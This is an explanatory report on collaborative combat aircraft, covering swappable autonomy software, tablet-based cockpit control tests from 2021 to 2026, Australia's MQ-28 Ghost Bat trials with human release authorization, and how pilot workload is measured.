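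Accounts differ on how quickly one company's software can replace another's. Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)* says software can move between aircraft in hours. Ben Bradley of Shield AI told Air & Space Forces Magazine that fitting it to a new type of aircraft takes weeks. Both may be right, since a swap is much faster once engineers have done the fitting. In February 2026, a YFQ-44A flew with Shield AI's Hivemind and switched to Anduril's Lattice before landing. Anduril said Lattice carried out the same test points as Hivemind. The flight showed that the aircraft could switch between the two programs, but not that they would fight in the same way.

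The contracts of June 2026 make further changes likely. The six suppliers in the pool are Anduril, Collins, Shield AI, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman. The U.S. Air Force says it can buy licenses from any of them at any time over six years, so the company that becomes the main supplier in 2027, after winning two six-month rounds of competition, may not keep that role.

The contracts also give pilots some influence. The Air Force will pay the full license fee only if the software provides a combat capability that meets its operators' needs and reflects their feedback. A company whose wingmen keep surprising their pilots could therefore lose money. But pilots may praise software that wins exercises even if they can't predict what it will do.

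### Can a pilot predict a wingman whose software may change?

Changing the software supplier should hardly affect vector steering, because a heading leaves little to interpret and the flight autonomy comes from the aircraft's manufacturer anyway. With an intercept order, the route might change. An attack order saves the pilot the most time, but its result is also the most likely to change with the software, since almost everything the pilot would like to predict depends on the supplier. One company's software might obey an order to attack both aircraft in the example by sending a wingman at each, while another's might obey it by sending both wingmen at the nearer one first.

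Lt. Col. Jensen, whose unit experiments with the aircraft, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Coming Soon* that the various aircraft and mission autonomies are "not equal" and that the unit would use their strengths. To do so, a pilot would at least have to know which software each wingman is carrying that day. The Air Force also wants A-GRA to provide a "common user experience." Familiar screens would make the wingmen easier to operate, but could also make it easier to forget that the software has changed.

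Fighter pilots can fly with human wingmen they barely know because those wingmen have gone through similar training and learned the same tactics. A-GRA mainly standardizes how programs connect, which is more like making sure that everyone's radio works. Human wingmen also change squadrons a few at a time, whereas Open Arsenal lists being able to give new behaviors to the entire uncrewed fleet at once as an advantage. That would spare pilots from having to remember which wingmen had the update, but it would also make everyone's experience with the old behavior less useful on the same day.

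A pilot may not need to predict a wingman's every turn. Mike Benitez of Shield AI calls confidence that matches what a system can do "justified confidence." O'Mara adds that such confidence is easier to build when the machine has tight limits on the decisions it may make. The Air Force could require the same limits of all six suppliers, for example that no wingman may leave its assigned target for another without a new order. The pilot would then know some things the wingman will not do, whichever company wrote its software. Wingmen would miss some opportunities as a result, including the exposed opponents that the Naval Research Laboratory's software can pursue.

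Jensen also wants to learn from the software by questioning it after a flight, much as pilots question each other, and in July 2026 researchers gave the unit a prototype for doing so. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Human-AI mission debrief enters Air Force through ARCADE* describes an assistant that analyzes the mission plan and flight data, then answers questions as if the wingman's pilot were in the room. Andrew Heier, who leads the project, acknowledges that the assistant is prone to hallucinations and bias, as other language models are. A convincing but wrong explanation could be worse than none, because the pilot would rely on it in the next fight.

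## Cockpit interfaces tested in flight, 2020 to 2026

Fighter pilots keep both hands on the controls for most of a fight, which limits how they can send commands to a collaborative combat aircraft. In most of the US flight tests since 2021, pilots or people standing in for them have used a tablet computer to do this.

An XQ-58A first flew beside an F-22 and an F-35 in December 2020, with a remote operator on the ground controlling the drone. Testers first used tablets the following summer, aboard a propeller plane.

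### The King Air test of August 2021

On August 25, 2021, someone aboard a Beechcraft King Air standing in for a fighter used a rugged tablet to send orders to an MQ-20 Avenger for about two hours, according to TWZ's *Here’s How Fighter Pilots Could Control “Loyal Wingmen” Via A Tablet* (2021). The King Air took off from San Diego and the Avenger from a General Atomics site in the Mojave Desert.

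The tablet ran the RCU-1000, an app from Autonodyne, a small software company in Boston. The app displays the status data a drone sends and lets the user give orders to a single drone or to a group. It doesn't include a radio, so both aircraft still need a datalink. Autonodyne said people had already used it to operate dozens of types of drone, including the UTAP-22, the first drone to carry Skyborg's software.

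A month earlier, an Avenger carrying an infrared sensor, which detects aircraft by their heat, had found, tracked and followed other aircraft on its own. An order from the tablet could therefore be fairly general. But the person holding the tablet was riding in a slow airplane, presumably with both hands free, so the test mainly checked the app and the radio connection.

### What the pilot sees and touches

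General Atomics released a picture of the RCU-1000's screen. A map of southern California fills most of it, with green and yellow zones that TWZ took to be geofences. A wheel of commands near the bottom includes "loiter" and "WPT," which probably stands for "waypoint," a location for the drone to fly to.

To give an order on a screen like this, a pilot would probably touch the wingman's symbol, then a command on the wheel, then a place on the map, with a fourth touch if the software requires confirmation. The pilot has to look at the screen for each touch, because the controls on flat glass can't be found by feel.

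Autonodyne's later product, Bashi, is also a tablet interface. Trimble, in *Bashi Tablet Unveiled As Interface Between F-22s, CCAs*, identified it as what F-22 pilots would use to direct their wingmen. According to Autonodyne (2026), the tablet listed all the orders the pilots sent in its late 2025 tests. A pilot who has just spent fifteen seconds avoiding a missile may not remember which orders went to which wingman, and the list would help.

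A map works well for ordering a wingman to loiter or fly to a waypoint, since the pilot mostly needs to know where it is and where it should go. To order an attack, the pilot also needs to know which sensors detected the target and how strong the evidence is that it is hostile. A red symbol on a map shows only that software has classified an aircraft as hostile. The screen would need to show the rest, and each addition takes up screen space and the pilot's time.

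### Seven tests, from the King Air to the YFQ-44A

Each test in the table used one wingman. None of the announcements included a measurement of the pilot's workload or a count of mistaken or repeated orders.

| Date | Crewed aircraft | Wingman | Interface | Datalink | Orders | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 25, 2021 | King Air | MQ-20 | RCU-1000 tablet | Not stated | Tasks chosen on the tablet | Not stated |
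| October 21, 2025 | F-22 | MQ-20 | Lockheed Martin's interface, on a tablet | L3Harris BANSHEE | A specific mission profile | General Atomics |
| Late 2025 | F-16 (Tucson) | MQ-20 | Bashi tablet | Not named | "Loyal wingman" missions | Air Force support |
| Late 2025 | F-22 (Edwards) | MQ-20 | Bashi tablet | Not named | "Loyal wingman" missions | Air Force support |
| February 13, 2026 | F-22 (Edwards) | MQ-20 | Bashi tablet | A tactical datalink, not named | Maneuvers, waypoints, air patrol, engaging an airborne threat | Air Force contract for the interface |
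| Spring 2026 | F-35, on the ground (Edwards) | MQ-20 | Bashi tablet | Satellites in low orbit | Maneuvers, waypoints, passing on tracks | Not stated |
| Early October 2026 | F-22 | YFQ-44A | Not named | Not named | Maneuvers and simulated combat tasks | Not stated |

On October 21, 2025, an F-22 pilot directed a drone from the cockpit over the Nevada Test and Training Range, the first publicly known case of an F-22 pilot doing so. TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission* notes that there may have been others in secret. Lockheed Martin and L3Harris took part, but General Atomics paid for the flight from its own research budget. The company announced the flight four weeks later, around the opening of the Dubai Airshow, while it was competing with Anduril for the Air Force's production contract.

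Breaking Defense's *In a first, F-22 pilot controls wingman drone from cockpit* and Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025) both confirm the date and the use of a tablet, but their information came from the companies. The companies agree about what happened in the air but differ over who deserves the credit. After General Atomics announced the test, Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works told reporters that it had "led and orchestrated" it.

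L3Harris supplied the same kind of radio for both aircraft, which avoided the mismatch that had required a gateway in 2020. The F-22's GRACE module, which linked the tablet to the radio, is an added computer that makes it easier for engineers to put new software on the fighter. Lockheed Martin (2025) says the pilot commanded the drone to fly "a specific mission profile," which could mean anything from a single touch that started a prepared mission to a series of choices made in flight.

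The tablet in Nevada ran Lockheed Martin's interface. At about the same time, the pilot of another F-22 used Bashi to direct an MQ-20 at Edwards Air Force Base in California, and an F-16 pilot did the same in Tucson, Arizona. Within three months, F-22 pilots had used two companies' interfaces to direct the same type of wingman. Using two interfaces is normal in research, but pilots' experience with one may not carry over to the other, particularly if the buttons are in different places.

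General Atomics and Autonodyne list the same orders for the February 13, 2026 test, except that only General Atomics includes "airborne threat engagement tasks." These come closest to a missile shot in any of the MQ-20 tests. General Atomics doesn't explain what served as the threat or whether the pilot had to approve a simulated shot after ordering the engagement. It also mentions "a live engagement between the MQ-20 and the F-22," which could mean a mock fight or just a live exchange of orders.

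That winter, ground operators were still directing the aircraft that the Air Force intended to buy. Military Times (2026) reported that a ground operator had controlled a YFQ-42A on its first semi-autonomous mission, which lasted more than four hours.

In the F-35 test in the spring, only the MQ-20 flew, for three and a half hours, while a pilot used a Bashi tablet in the cockpit of the parked fighter, according to Autonodyne (2026). The orders traveled through satellites in low orbit, so the drone could be beyond the horizon. The test was useful for checking the connection, but it revealed very little about using a tablet in a fight, because the pilot had no airplane to fly and felt no g-forces.

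General Atomics' *GA-ASI and U.S. Air Force Demonstrate Advanced Manned-Unmanned Teaming* (2026) reports that the MQ-20 also passed ADS-B tracks back to the F-35. ADS-B is a system in which aircraft, mostly civilian ones, continually broadcast their identity and position. These tracks are among the easiest for a wingman to supply because the aircraft being tracked identifies itself, which a hostile fighter would not do.

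By the summer of 2026, crewed fighters were flying beside both types of CCA but not directing them. In July, for example, an F-35A flew in formation with a YFQ-44A. According to D'Urso, Anduril told reporters that it had already tested the control software in simulations and on the aircraft, and that it expected the first in-flight demonstrations within weeks or months.

The F-22 flight followed in early October. It involved test units from Edwards and from Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, a software engineering group, the F-22 program office and the Air Force's experimental unit for CCAs, according to 曾. The interface was probably Bashi, given Trimble's report and the Air Force's contract with Autonodyne, though the published accounts do not name it.

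### Tablets, sticks, voices and keypads

Michael Atwood, whose company, General Atomics, supplied the wingman for six of the seven tests, has doubts about tablets. On a podcast in 2024, he recalled flying in a jet with one. "It was really hard to fly the airplane," he said, let alone operate its weapons and keep track of another aircraft. This is one man's experience, but his own company had been demonstrating the equipment he criticized, so he had little reason to exaggerate the difficulty.

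Placing the tablet is part of the difficulty. Many military pilots already strap one to a thigh, and the Air Force could put the wingman controls there too. An F-22 pilot keeps the right hand on the stick and the left on the throttle, so using a thigh tablet means letting go of one of them and looking down. Two jets approaching each other at a combined 1,900 kilometers per hour come 2.6 kilometers closer in five seconds. Looking down for that long is probably acceptable when they are 80 kilometers apart, but it is more dangerous in a tight turn with other aircraft nearby.

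A hard turn also makes the tablet harder to use. At 7 g, a forearm and hand that weigh 2 kilograms feel as if they weigh 14, and looking down under a heavy helmet strains the neck. The pilot can rest a hand while using a tablet on the thigh, but has to reach out for a touchscreen on the instrument panel. Many touchscreens don't respond to ordinary glove fabric, and a gloved fingertip covers more of the screen than a bare one, so the buttons need to be larger.

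#### Pointing with a finger or a thumb

For decades, fighter designers have put switches on the throttle and stick so that pilots don't have to let go, an arrangement called HOTAS ("hands on throttle and stick"). One of the controls moves a cursor on the cockpit displays, and a pilot could use it to select a wingman and a target.

The cursor is slow, though. *Performance, Characteristics, and Error Rates of Cursor Control Devices* compares it with a thumbstick, a trackpad, a trackball and a touchscreen on a standard pointing task. The main measure is throughput, which combines the difficulty of a movement with the time it takes. A common formula for the difficulty, in bits, is

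log₂(distance to the target ÷ width of the target + 1).

Dividing this by the time in seconds gives the throughput. The HOTAS cursor was the slowest of the five devices at 0.7 bits per second, and the touchscreen was the fastest at 3.7.

For a button 1 centimeter wide and 15 centimeters away, the difficulty is log₂ 16, or 4 bits. At these rates, selecting it would take about 5.7 seconds with the HOTAS cursor and 1.1 seconds with a finger. An order that requires three such selections would take 17 seconds with the cursor and a little over 3 with the touchscreen. These are rough estimates, and a shaking cockpit would reduce the touchscreen's advantage somewhat, but the difference helps explain why developers began with a touchscreen.

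Making the button 2 centimeters wide reduces the difficulty to about 3.1 bits. In the experiments, people also made more errors with every device as the targets got smaller. But fewer large buttons fit on a tablet, so the designer may have to put some commands on a second page, which takes another touch to reach.

Touchscreens can work under vibration. Lanoix, Rawal and Doyon-Poulin (2023) had 20 people enter flight data with four kinds of on-screen control and three mechanical ones, under constant vibration and while doing a tracking task. They finished faster with on-screen keypads. The choice of on-screen control therefore seems to matter, although steady vibration is much gentler than a fighter's maneuvers to avoid a missile.

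Accidental touches matter more when a button can start an attack. *Anti-Mistouch Design and Usability Evaluation* recommends fitting the touch areas to the pilot's hand movements, keeping them away from places prone to vibration and giving feedback the pilot can clearly recognize. It also says designers can adjust how long a finger must stay on a button. A well-designed tablet might accept a quick tap for "loiter" and require a longer press for "attack." The longer press would prevent some accidental commands, but it wouldn't give the pilot more information about the target.

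Giving a wingman command its own HOTAS switch would avoid the slow cursor. A pilot could order a wingman to rejoin with one press, without looking. This would suit the few orders that pilots need most urgently, but there isn't much room for more because the throttle and stick already carry switches for the fighter's own radar, weapons and radios.

#### Looking, speaking and a keypad on the wrist

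Pilots could also select things by looking at them. *Eye Gaze Controlled Interfaces for Head Mounted and Multi-Functional Displays* (2020) reports an experiment in which people selected targets with a joystick and with head and eye movements. Selections took an average of 4.5 seconds with the joystick and 3.0 seconds with head and eye movements. Participants also rated the head and eye method as less demanding, averaging 38 on the NASA Task Load Index, a workload questionnaire, against 46 for the joystick. Usability ratings for the two methods did not differ significantly.

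Andrews's pilots gave about 15 orders per simulated fight. If every order took three selections, the faster method, which saves a second and a half per selection, would save about a minute over a fight of up to ten minutes. If the symbols appeared in the helmet display, the pilot could also keep looking outside. However, people look at many things they don't intend to attack, so a designer would still want a button press to confirm the choice.

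Speech leaves the pilot's eyes free and can leave the hands free too. A pilot can give an order such as "intercept target 1" in one step, without a menu. In the same simulated fights, though, the pilots repeated about one order in eight and still needed the joystick. Speech is harder to use in a real cockpit. Pilots in a hard turn tense their muscles and breathe in short bursts to stay conscious, which changes how they sound, and they may need to talk to others on the radio at that moment. Voice seems better for the quieter minutes before a fight than during it.

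Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, note that current interfaces often accept only one kind of input, usually touch. They argue that accepting several kinds would be more flexible and robust. A pilot might give long orders by voice and use the tablet when the radio is busy. But the pilot would have to practice several methods and decide which to use.

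*Assessing Control Devices for the Supervisory Control of Autonomous Wingmen* (Palmer, Donadio and colleagues, 2019) describes a planned experiment comparing three devices for directing autonomous wingmen. Sixty people were to fly simulated missions with autonomous F-16s as wingmen, each using a Microsoft Sidewinder joystick, an F-35 throttle and stick, or a gaming keypad worn on the wrist. They would direct the wingmen by calling "plays," short commands that each start a whole task.

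The researchers intended to record brain activity, heartbeat, sweating and eye movements, and to observe how much people relied on the wingmen. Eye movements would have been especially useful because they could show how long each device kept people from looking elsewhere.

Palmer and colleagues do not appear to have published any results. A wrist keypad has advantages, since people can feel its keys through a glove and it moves with the arm. But if the pilot needs the other hand to press the keys, that hand has to leave the stick or throttle, as it would for a tablet. Nobody seems to have tested a wrist keypad in any of the US flights with fighters.

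#### Changing the cockpit

Designers can also build the wingman controls into the fighter's own displays instead of using a tablet. Collins Aerospace has built a cockpit demonstrator to show how this might look. Task & Purpose's *What it might be like for Air Force fighter pilots to command* describes a missile warning that reaches the pilot through a vibration, a signal on the main control panel and another on the display in front of the eyes. A pilot can notice a vibration while looking elsewhere, but a tablet on the thigh can't provide that warning unless it is connected to such a system.

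Built-in controls could also put the wingmen on the same map as the fighter's own fused tracks. If a tablet has its own map, the pilot has to work out whether symbols on the two displays represent the same aircraft. This takes time, and a mistake could lead the pilot to order an attack on the wrong aircraft.

Changing the fighter's own displays is costly because they also show information the pilot needs for flying and using weapons, so engineers have to test any change thoroughly to be sure it doesn't interfere. TWZ expected a tablet, as a separate device, to be a quick and cheap addition to many types of aircraft. The Air Force has budgeted for 142 tablets for its F-22s. According to TWZ, John Clark, who headed the Skunk Works in 2024, said that a tablet or other touchscreen might be "the fastest way to begin experimentation," but might not be the final answer.

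The Air Force is nevertheless spending more on the interface. HigherGov, a website that tracks government contracts, lists a contract for a "human machine interface" that the Air Force awarded to Autonodyne without competition. Its ceiling has risen from $4.95 million to $25 million, and the Air Force can place orders under it until July 2028. Autonodyne has probably been developing Bashi under this contract, although the listing doesn't name the product. Tablets bought as a temporary measure could stay in F-22 cockpits for years because they work well enough and replacing them would be expensive.

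### Mostly one wingman, and no enemy fighting back

The tests have shown that a pilot alone in a fighter can send an order to an uncrewed jet and have the jet carry it out. Engineers have made this work from three types of fighter, counting the parked F-35, and with both a surrogate and an actual CCA. This is progress since the 2020 test, when a connector came loose.

The tablet tests paired each fighter with one CCA, but the Air Force has planned on two for each advanced fighter. A second CCA makes it possible for the pilot to give an order to the wrong one or forget about one while directing the other. It also adds a touch to many orders.

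In some test flights, one person has directed two aircraft. *Battle Manager-Pilot Commands AI-controlled Aircraft In Real Time During Skunk Works Test* (The Aviationist, 2024) reports a demonstration in which a person in an L-39 directed two L-29s. A photograph published by TWZ shows the touchscreen in the back seat, so the person using it could presumably leave the flying to someone in front. The July 2025 flights with an F-16C and an F-15E are better evidence, because each pilot controlled two Valkyries. They show that a pilot can control two aircraft in a training scenario, but not how often an order went wrong or what the pilots neglected while controlling the Valkyries.

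Neither the companies nor the Air Force has reported that any of the seven tests included an opponent free to maneuver, jam the datalink or shoot back. A General Atomics spokesman described the flight in Nevada as a "hypothetical mission." Starting without such an opponent was reasonable, since a failed connection in a large mock battle would have wasted the other participants' time. But an enemy affects the use of the interface as well as the wingman. Targets that turn away or split up make the pilot change orders already sent, and an incoming missile can interrupt the pilot between the second and third touches.

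Better data would not be hard to collect. The tablet's software could probably record every touch, including canceled and misdirected orders, and a small camera could measure how long the pilot looked down. Researchers already know how to measure workload: Scielzo and Lin collected ratings from people directing four simulated CCAs with a tablet in an F-16 simulator. The Air Force may have gathered such figures in flight without releasing them, which would be understandable for a weapon still in development. Until it publishes some, readers have only the sellers' word for claims such as the Skunk Works head's description of an interface as "simple and intuitive."

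After the F-35 test, the Air Force turned to more flight testing and developing tactics for pilots and wingmen, according to Autonodyne. The Emerald Flag exercise planned for December 2026 should be a harder setting. If fighter pilots direct CCAs there, they will have to do it amid many other aircraft and other people's radio calls. Trevithick (2026), in *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise*, calls the exercise a completely new opportunity to test how CCAs work with crewed aircraft.

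## Australia's MQ-28 trials

Australia's two best-known trials of a collaborative combat aircraft used the MQ-28 Ghost Bat, which Boeing designed in Australia. In both trials, the operator sat in the cabin of an E-7A Wedgetail and had no piloting duties. The Royal Australian Air Force uses the E-7A, a radar aircraft, to watch the sky and direct other aircraft. A fighter crew helped with the second trial, a live missile shot, but the permission to fire came from the E-7A.

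The MQ-28 first flew in 2021. It is 11.7 meters long, and the Australian Department of Defence (2025) gives its range as more than 2,000 nautical miles (about 3,700 kilometers). Ground crews can fit different sensors in its nose. Two people at a ground control station normally operate it, one for launch and recovery and one for the mission, but an operator in another aircraft can also take control. Boeing took part in the early stages of the US program until the US Air Force dropped the company in 2024.

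In *Press Conference, Woomera* (Australian Department of Defence, 2025), Defence Industry Minister Pat Conroy called the MQ-28 "more than a drone" because a drone typically has an operator piloting it constantly. The trials give some idea of what an MQ-28 operator does instead.

### One operator and three MQ-28s, one of them digital

Until 2025 the MQ-28 had flown only from Woomera, a large test range in South Australia. That year the air force also took it to RAAF Base Tindal, one of its main bases, for Exercise Carlsbad. The Australian Department of Defence (2025) describes the deployment as practice in moving the aircraft and operating it somewhere unfamiliar.

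The first of the two E-7A trials, which Boeing (2025) announced on June 16, took place at Woomera, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Key milestone in development of Australian made combat drone* (2025). A single operator aboard the E-7A took control of two MQ-28s in flight and a third simulated in software, and sent them on a mission against an airborne target. The MQ-28s practiced flying ahead of a crewed aircraft to protect it. The operator's title was Mission Execution Custodian, according to EX2's *USAF demonstrates MUM-T with F-15 and F-16 and Kratos XQ-58A*, so the job probably resembled that of the mission operator on the ground.

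It isn't clear whether the target was real. The Aviationist's *RAAF MQ-28A Ghost Bat Teams Up with E-7A Wedgetail AEW&C Aircraft* (2025) calls it simulated, while Boeing called it airborne. Adding a digital MQ-28 was an inexpensive way to test whether one person could keep track of three, but a digital aircraft doesn't have hardware faults or get in another jet's way.

Boeing developed the control software with Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group and the US Air Force Research Laboratory, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Boeing, RAAF demonstrate airborne control of multiple MQ-28 drones* (2025). None of these organizations has said what orders the operator sent, or how much each order left the software to decide. The US pilots who each controlled two Valkyries that summer had the same number of real drones as the MQ-28 operator, but they were flying in fighters.

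The air force finished this series of demonstrations in July 2025, four and a half months early. By September the MQ-28s had made more than 130 flights, totaling more than 150 hours. Engineers had also run over 20,000 hours of tests on a "digital twin," a computer model of the aircraft. Simulation is a safe way to find software faults, but the model includes only the problems its designers thought of.

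### The missile shot of December 8, 2025

In the second trial, an MQ-28 at Woomera fired an AIM-120, the air force's standard medium-range air-to-air missile, and destroyed a Phoenix, a small jet used as a target. The MQ-28 carried the missile on a pylon under its body. Wing Commander Phillip Parsons said the team went from the idea to the shot in nine months, according to the Australian Department of Defence (2025).

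The table follows Boeing (2025), the most detailed account available. The MQ-28, the E-7A and a two-seat F/A-18F Super Hornet fighter took off from separate places.

| Step | Who did it | What remains undisclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Taking control of the MQ-28 in flight | An operator aboard the E-7A | Who could take control back, and how |
| Identifying and tracking the target | The F/A-18F, flying in formation with the MQ-28 | Which sensor found it, and which crew member identified it |
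| Sharing the targeting data | All three aircraft received it | The datalink and any delay |
| Moving into position to fire | The MQ-28 | Whether the operator chose the position |
| Giving release consent | The E-7A | What the operator could see, and how long the decision took |
| Firing the missile | The MQ-28 | Whether software chose the exact moment |
| Sending corrections to the missile in flight | Not stated | Whether it needed any, and from which aircraft |

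Early reports were less certain about which aircraft found the target. TWZ's *MQ-28 Ghost Bat Has Fired An AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* noted that photographs of the trial didn't show the infrared sensor that some MQ-28s carry, and suggested that the E-7A might have supplied the target's position. Air Marshal Stephen Chappell, the chief of the air force, gave an account that fits Boeing's better. In the Australian Department of Defence's *Press Conference, Sydney* (2025), he described a handoff of the target to the E-7A, whose "custodian" then gave the MQ-28 authority to fire.

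Neither Boeing nor the air force has said whether the operator aboard the E-7A was using the aircraft's own powerful radar to track the target. An operator with a separate radar track could have compared it with the Super Hornet's and noticed any disagreement. Without one, the operator was relying on the Super Hornet's track when approving the shot. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Australian MQ-28 CCA Downs Drone in Milestone Air-to-Air Test* reports that Boeing and the air force also did not say whether the MQ-28 could have identified and tracked the target by itself.

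Identifying the target was probably the easiest part of the trial, because the crews knew before takeoff that they would be shooting down a target drone over a test range. Boeing and the air force both called the scenario realistic. The sequence of tasks may well have been, but the operator didn't have to decide whether a distant aircraft was a hostile fighter or an off-course airliner, and neither organization has reported that the target jammed the datalink or fired back.

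#### What the operator authorized

Chappell said the operator provided "the command authorities for the MQ-28 to deploy, engage and fire." This could mean three separate permissions or a single one covering everything from leaving formation to launching the missile. If it was a single permission, the operator committed the MQ-28 to the attack before it was in position. Boeing said the authorization came after the MQ-28 had adjusted its position. If so, the operator decided later, with newer information about the target and less time for that information to become outdated before launch.

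For the shot, one crewed aircraft identified the target and another gave permission to fire. Software flew the MQ-28 into position and carried out the launch, which is a considerable achievement. Boeing called this an "autonomous weapon engagement" and said that it demonstrated "autonomous end-to-end combat capabilities," which is an overstatement if it means the MQ-28 also found the target and decided whether to attack it.

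Boeing also described the shot as the first by an autonomous aircraft using an AIM-120. Turkey's uncrewed Kizilelma had already destroyed a target drone, but with a Turkish missile. The Australian Department of Defence claimed only that the MQ-28 was one of the first.

### The fighter beside the wingman was not directing it

Under the US plan, the Super Hornet would have directed the MQ-28. At Woomera, the E-7A directed it instead, while the Super Hornet flew beside the MQ-28 and found its target. The Australian Department of Defence called the MQ-28 a loyal wingman to the E-7A, with the Super Hornet in support.

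This arrangement spared the Super Hornet's crew from sending orders while flying close to another jet. It also gave the decision to fire to someone who wasn't maneuvering a fighter, which is one argument for using battle managers. However, the Super Hornet's crew, who were nearest the target, had no publicly known way to stop the shot themselves. If they had noticed something wrong after handing over the track, they might have had to radio the E-7A and hope its operator could act before the launch. A direct veto would solve this, and the air force may have given the crew one without mentioning it.

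The arrangement also needed more links than a fighter directing its own wingman would. Target data had to reach the E-7A, and authorization had to go from the E-7A to the MQ-28. Losing either link could have prevented the shot, even if the Super Hornet was beside the MQ-28 and tracking the target.

Australia may not be able to rely on E-7As for every MQ-28. Conroy has said the government wants at least three uncrewed aircraft for each crewed combat aircraft. At that minimum ratio, twelve fighters would fly with 36 MQ-28s, which would need 18 operators if each handled two real aircraft, as in June 2025. The air force could instead give each operator more aircraft or let fighter crews direct some of them. Chappell has said the MQ-28 is meant to work "particularly" with the F-35, the Super Hornet and the Growler, the Super Hornet's electronic warfare version, so the E-7A may not keep the role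 it has had in these trials.

Boeing advertises in *MQ-28 Ghost Bat* that the aircraft carries out parts of a mission with a "minimal increase in workload for crewed platforms." This could easily have been true for the Super Hornet's crew in the December trial, since someone else was sending the orders. Boeing has not published workload measurements for the crew or for the E-7A's operator.

### An American F-15EX and an MQ-28

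In the summer of 2026, a US Air Force crew flew an F-15EX alongside an MQ-28 over the Philippine Sea, according to King's *F-15EX returns to Pacific*. The flight was part of Valiant Shield, a large multinational exercise that ended on July 1, and the MQ-28 was operating from the island of Rota in the Northern Marianas. On July 8, the Air Force described the fighter's deployment to Kadena Air Base in Japan and its work with the MQ-28 in a single sentence, which could be misread to mean that the two aircraft trained together in Japan.

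Neither air force has reported that the F-15EX's crew sent the MQ-28 any orders. Newdick (2026), in *F-15EX And Ghost Bat Team Up Over Pacific During Valiant Shield*, notes that there is no information on whether the two aircraft were connected, and that they may have flown in formation just for photographs. The Aviationist's report on the flight (2026) leaves open the possibility that the crew took control of the MQ-28, since US fighter pilots had controlled drones before.

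Some evidence suggests the flight was more than a photo opportunity. The US unit that experiments with CCAs took part in the exercise, and The Aviationist thinks the MQ-28 was probably a surrogate for the FQ-42 and FQ-44. Before the exercise, Pacific Air Forces, the US command in the region, said flying the MQ-28 with fighters would help refine tactics. But formation flying might have been enough to do that, and someone on Rota could have been directing the MQ-28 throughout.

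An order from the F-15EX to the MQ-28 would have been valuable evidence about whether Australia and the United States can share wingmen, which flying side by side doesn't test. Conroy has said that the two countries signed a memorandum on a common architecture for CCAs, and Chappell called the MQ-28 "completely interchangeable" with what the Americans and other partners are developing. If so, each country's crews should be able to direct the other's wingmen.

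### The first bomb and Australia's policy on human authorization

In 2026 Boeing also flew the MQ-28 from Point Mugu, a US Navy base in California. Boeing's *MQ-28 logs first international flights in allied airspace* (2026) reports three flights over the Pacific. In a later test there, an MQ-28 dropped its first bomb, a GBU-39/B Small Diameter Bomb. Boeing had made the test public by December 1.

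The software flew the aircraft to a release point, choosing a path that reduced its exposure to simulated threats. A Boeing operator at a ground control station then authorized the attack, according to Australian Defence Magazine's *Boeing MQ-28 Ghost Bat successfully executes first air-to-ground strike* (2026). *Boeing’s MQ-28 Ghost Bat Drops Its First Air-To-Ground Weapon* (Newdick and Rogoway, 2026) points out that the bomb in Boeing's video was inert. Boeing has not disclosed the target.

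In both weapons tests, the MQ-28 waited for a person's approval before using its weapon. Colin Miller, who heads Boeing's advanced development division, said after the bomb test that the company was "keeping humans firmly in control." But he was speaking for Boeing, which also employed the person who authorized the bomb. Safety rules at a test range would probably require human approval whatever the air force intended to do in a war.

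The Australian government does not appear to have published a rule on who must authorize an MQ-28's weapons in combat. The closest to an official statement is Chappell's description of the December 2025 shot, which covers only that trial. The US Air Force goes further in *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, promising that only a human operator will decide to release a CCA's weapon. Australia may well intend to do the same, but until it says so, the trials leave open whether an operator would have to approve each missile or could give an MQ-28 standing permission to defend an E-7A.

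### Orders and status in late 2026

Australia has contracted for 18 MQ-28s, according to Newdick and Rogoway. Eight are Block 1 test aircraft, nine are the improved Block 2, and one is the first Block 3, a larger version meant for combat. The latest order, for six of the Block 2 aircraft and the Block 3, was part of an A$1.4 billion (about US$930 million) package that the government announced the day after the missile shot. The package also pays for development, sensors, control systems and ground facilities, so the price of each MQ-28 is much less than a seventh of the total. The government wants each to cost a tenth as much as a crewed combat aircraft.

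Conroy said in December 2025 that the first Block 2 would be finished by the end of 2026, and Boeing was building it in July. The government intends the MQ-28 to enter service with the air force but has not announced a date.

Boeing says the Block 3 will have wings about 25 percent larger and could carry two AIM-120s internally. An operator directing two aircraft, as in the June 2025 trial, would then have at least four missiles to authorize. Neither Boeing nor the air force has said whether one approval could cover more than one missile.

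## Whether wingmen relieve the pilot or add to the workload

A wingman can take over some of a fighter pilot's most dangerous work by flying ahead to search for the enemy, drawing fire, and attacking aircraft that the pilot would otherwise have to attack. According to Hodges, the Air Force said that the July 2025 flight with two Valkyries per fighter had reduced pilot workload. What that reduction means depends largely on what the Air Force was comparing the flight with.

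Supervising the wingmen is a new task for pilots, who must still fly their own fighters. Jason Clark, a retired Air Force officer who led work on autonomy at Raytheon, told TWZ in 2022 that what pilots least wanted was "an additional level of information management" in the cockpit.

The claims that drone wingmen relieve the pilot and that they add to the workload can both be true. A pilot with three drones might have less to do than one facing four enemy aircraft alone, but more than one leading three trained humans, who need less watching. Clark's goal was for directing drones to take no more effort than talking to human wingmen does now. That seems the right standard, and testing it would require measuring the same pilots' workload with drones and with human wingmen.

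### How researchers measure workload

Researchers can't observe mental effort directly, so they infer it, most commonly by asking people to rate their own workload. In the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a person who has just finished a task rates its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, the effort it took, the frustration it caused and how badly it went, each on a scale up to 100.

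*Multimodal workload assessment during simulator-based instrument flight training* gives two ways to combine these ratings. The raw score is their average. For the weighted score, the person also goes through the 15 possible pairs of ratings and picks the more important one in each pair. The number of times a rating wins is its weight, so with ratings R and weights W,

weighted score = (R₁W₁ + R₂W₂ + … + R₆W₆) ÷ 15.

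Suppose a pilot gives 80 for mental demand, 85 for time pressure, 70 for effort, 50 for performance, 45 for frustration and 30 for physical demand. The raw score is 60. If the pilot also ranks the six factors in that order of importance, the weights are 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the weighted score is 73. Anyone comparing two experiments needs to know which score each one used.

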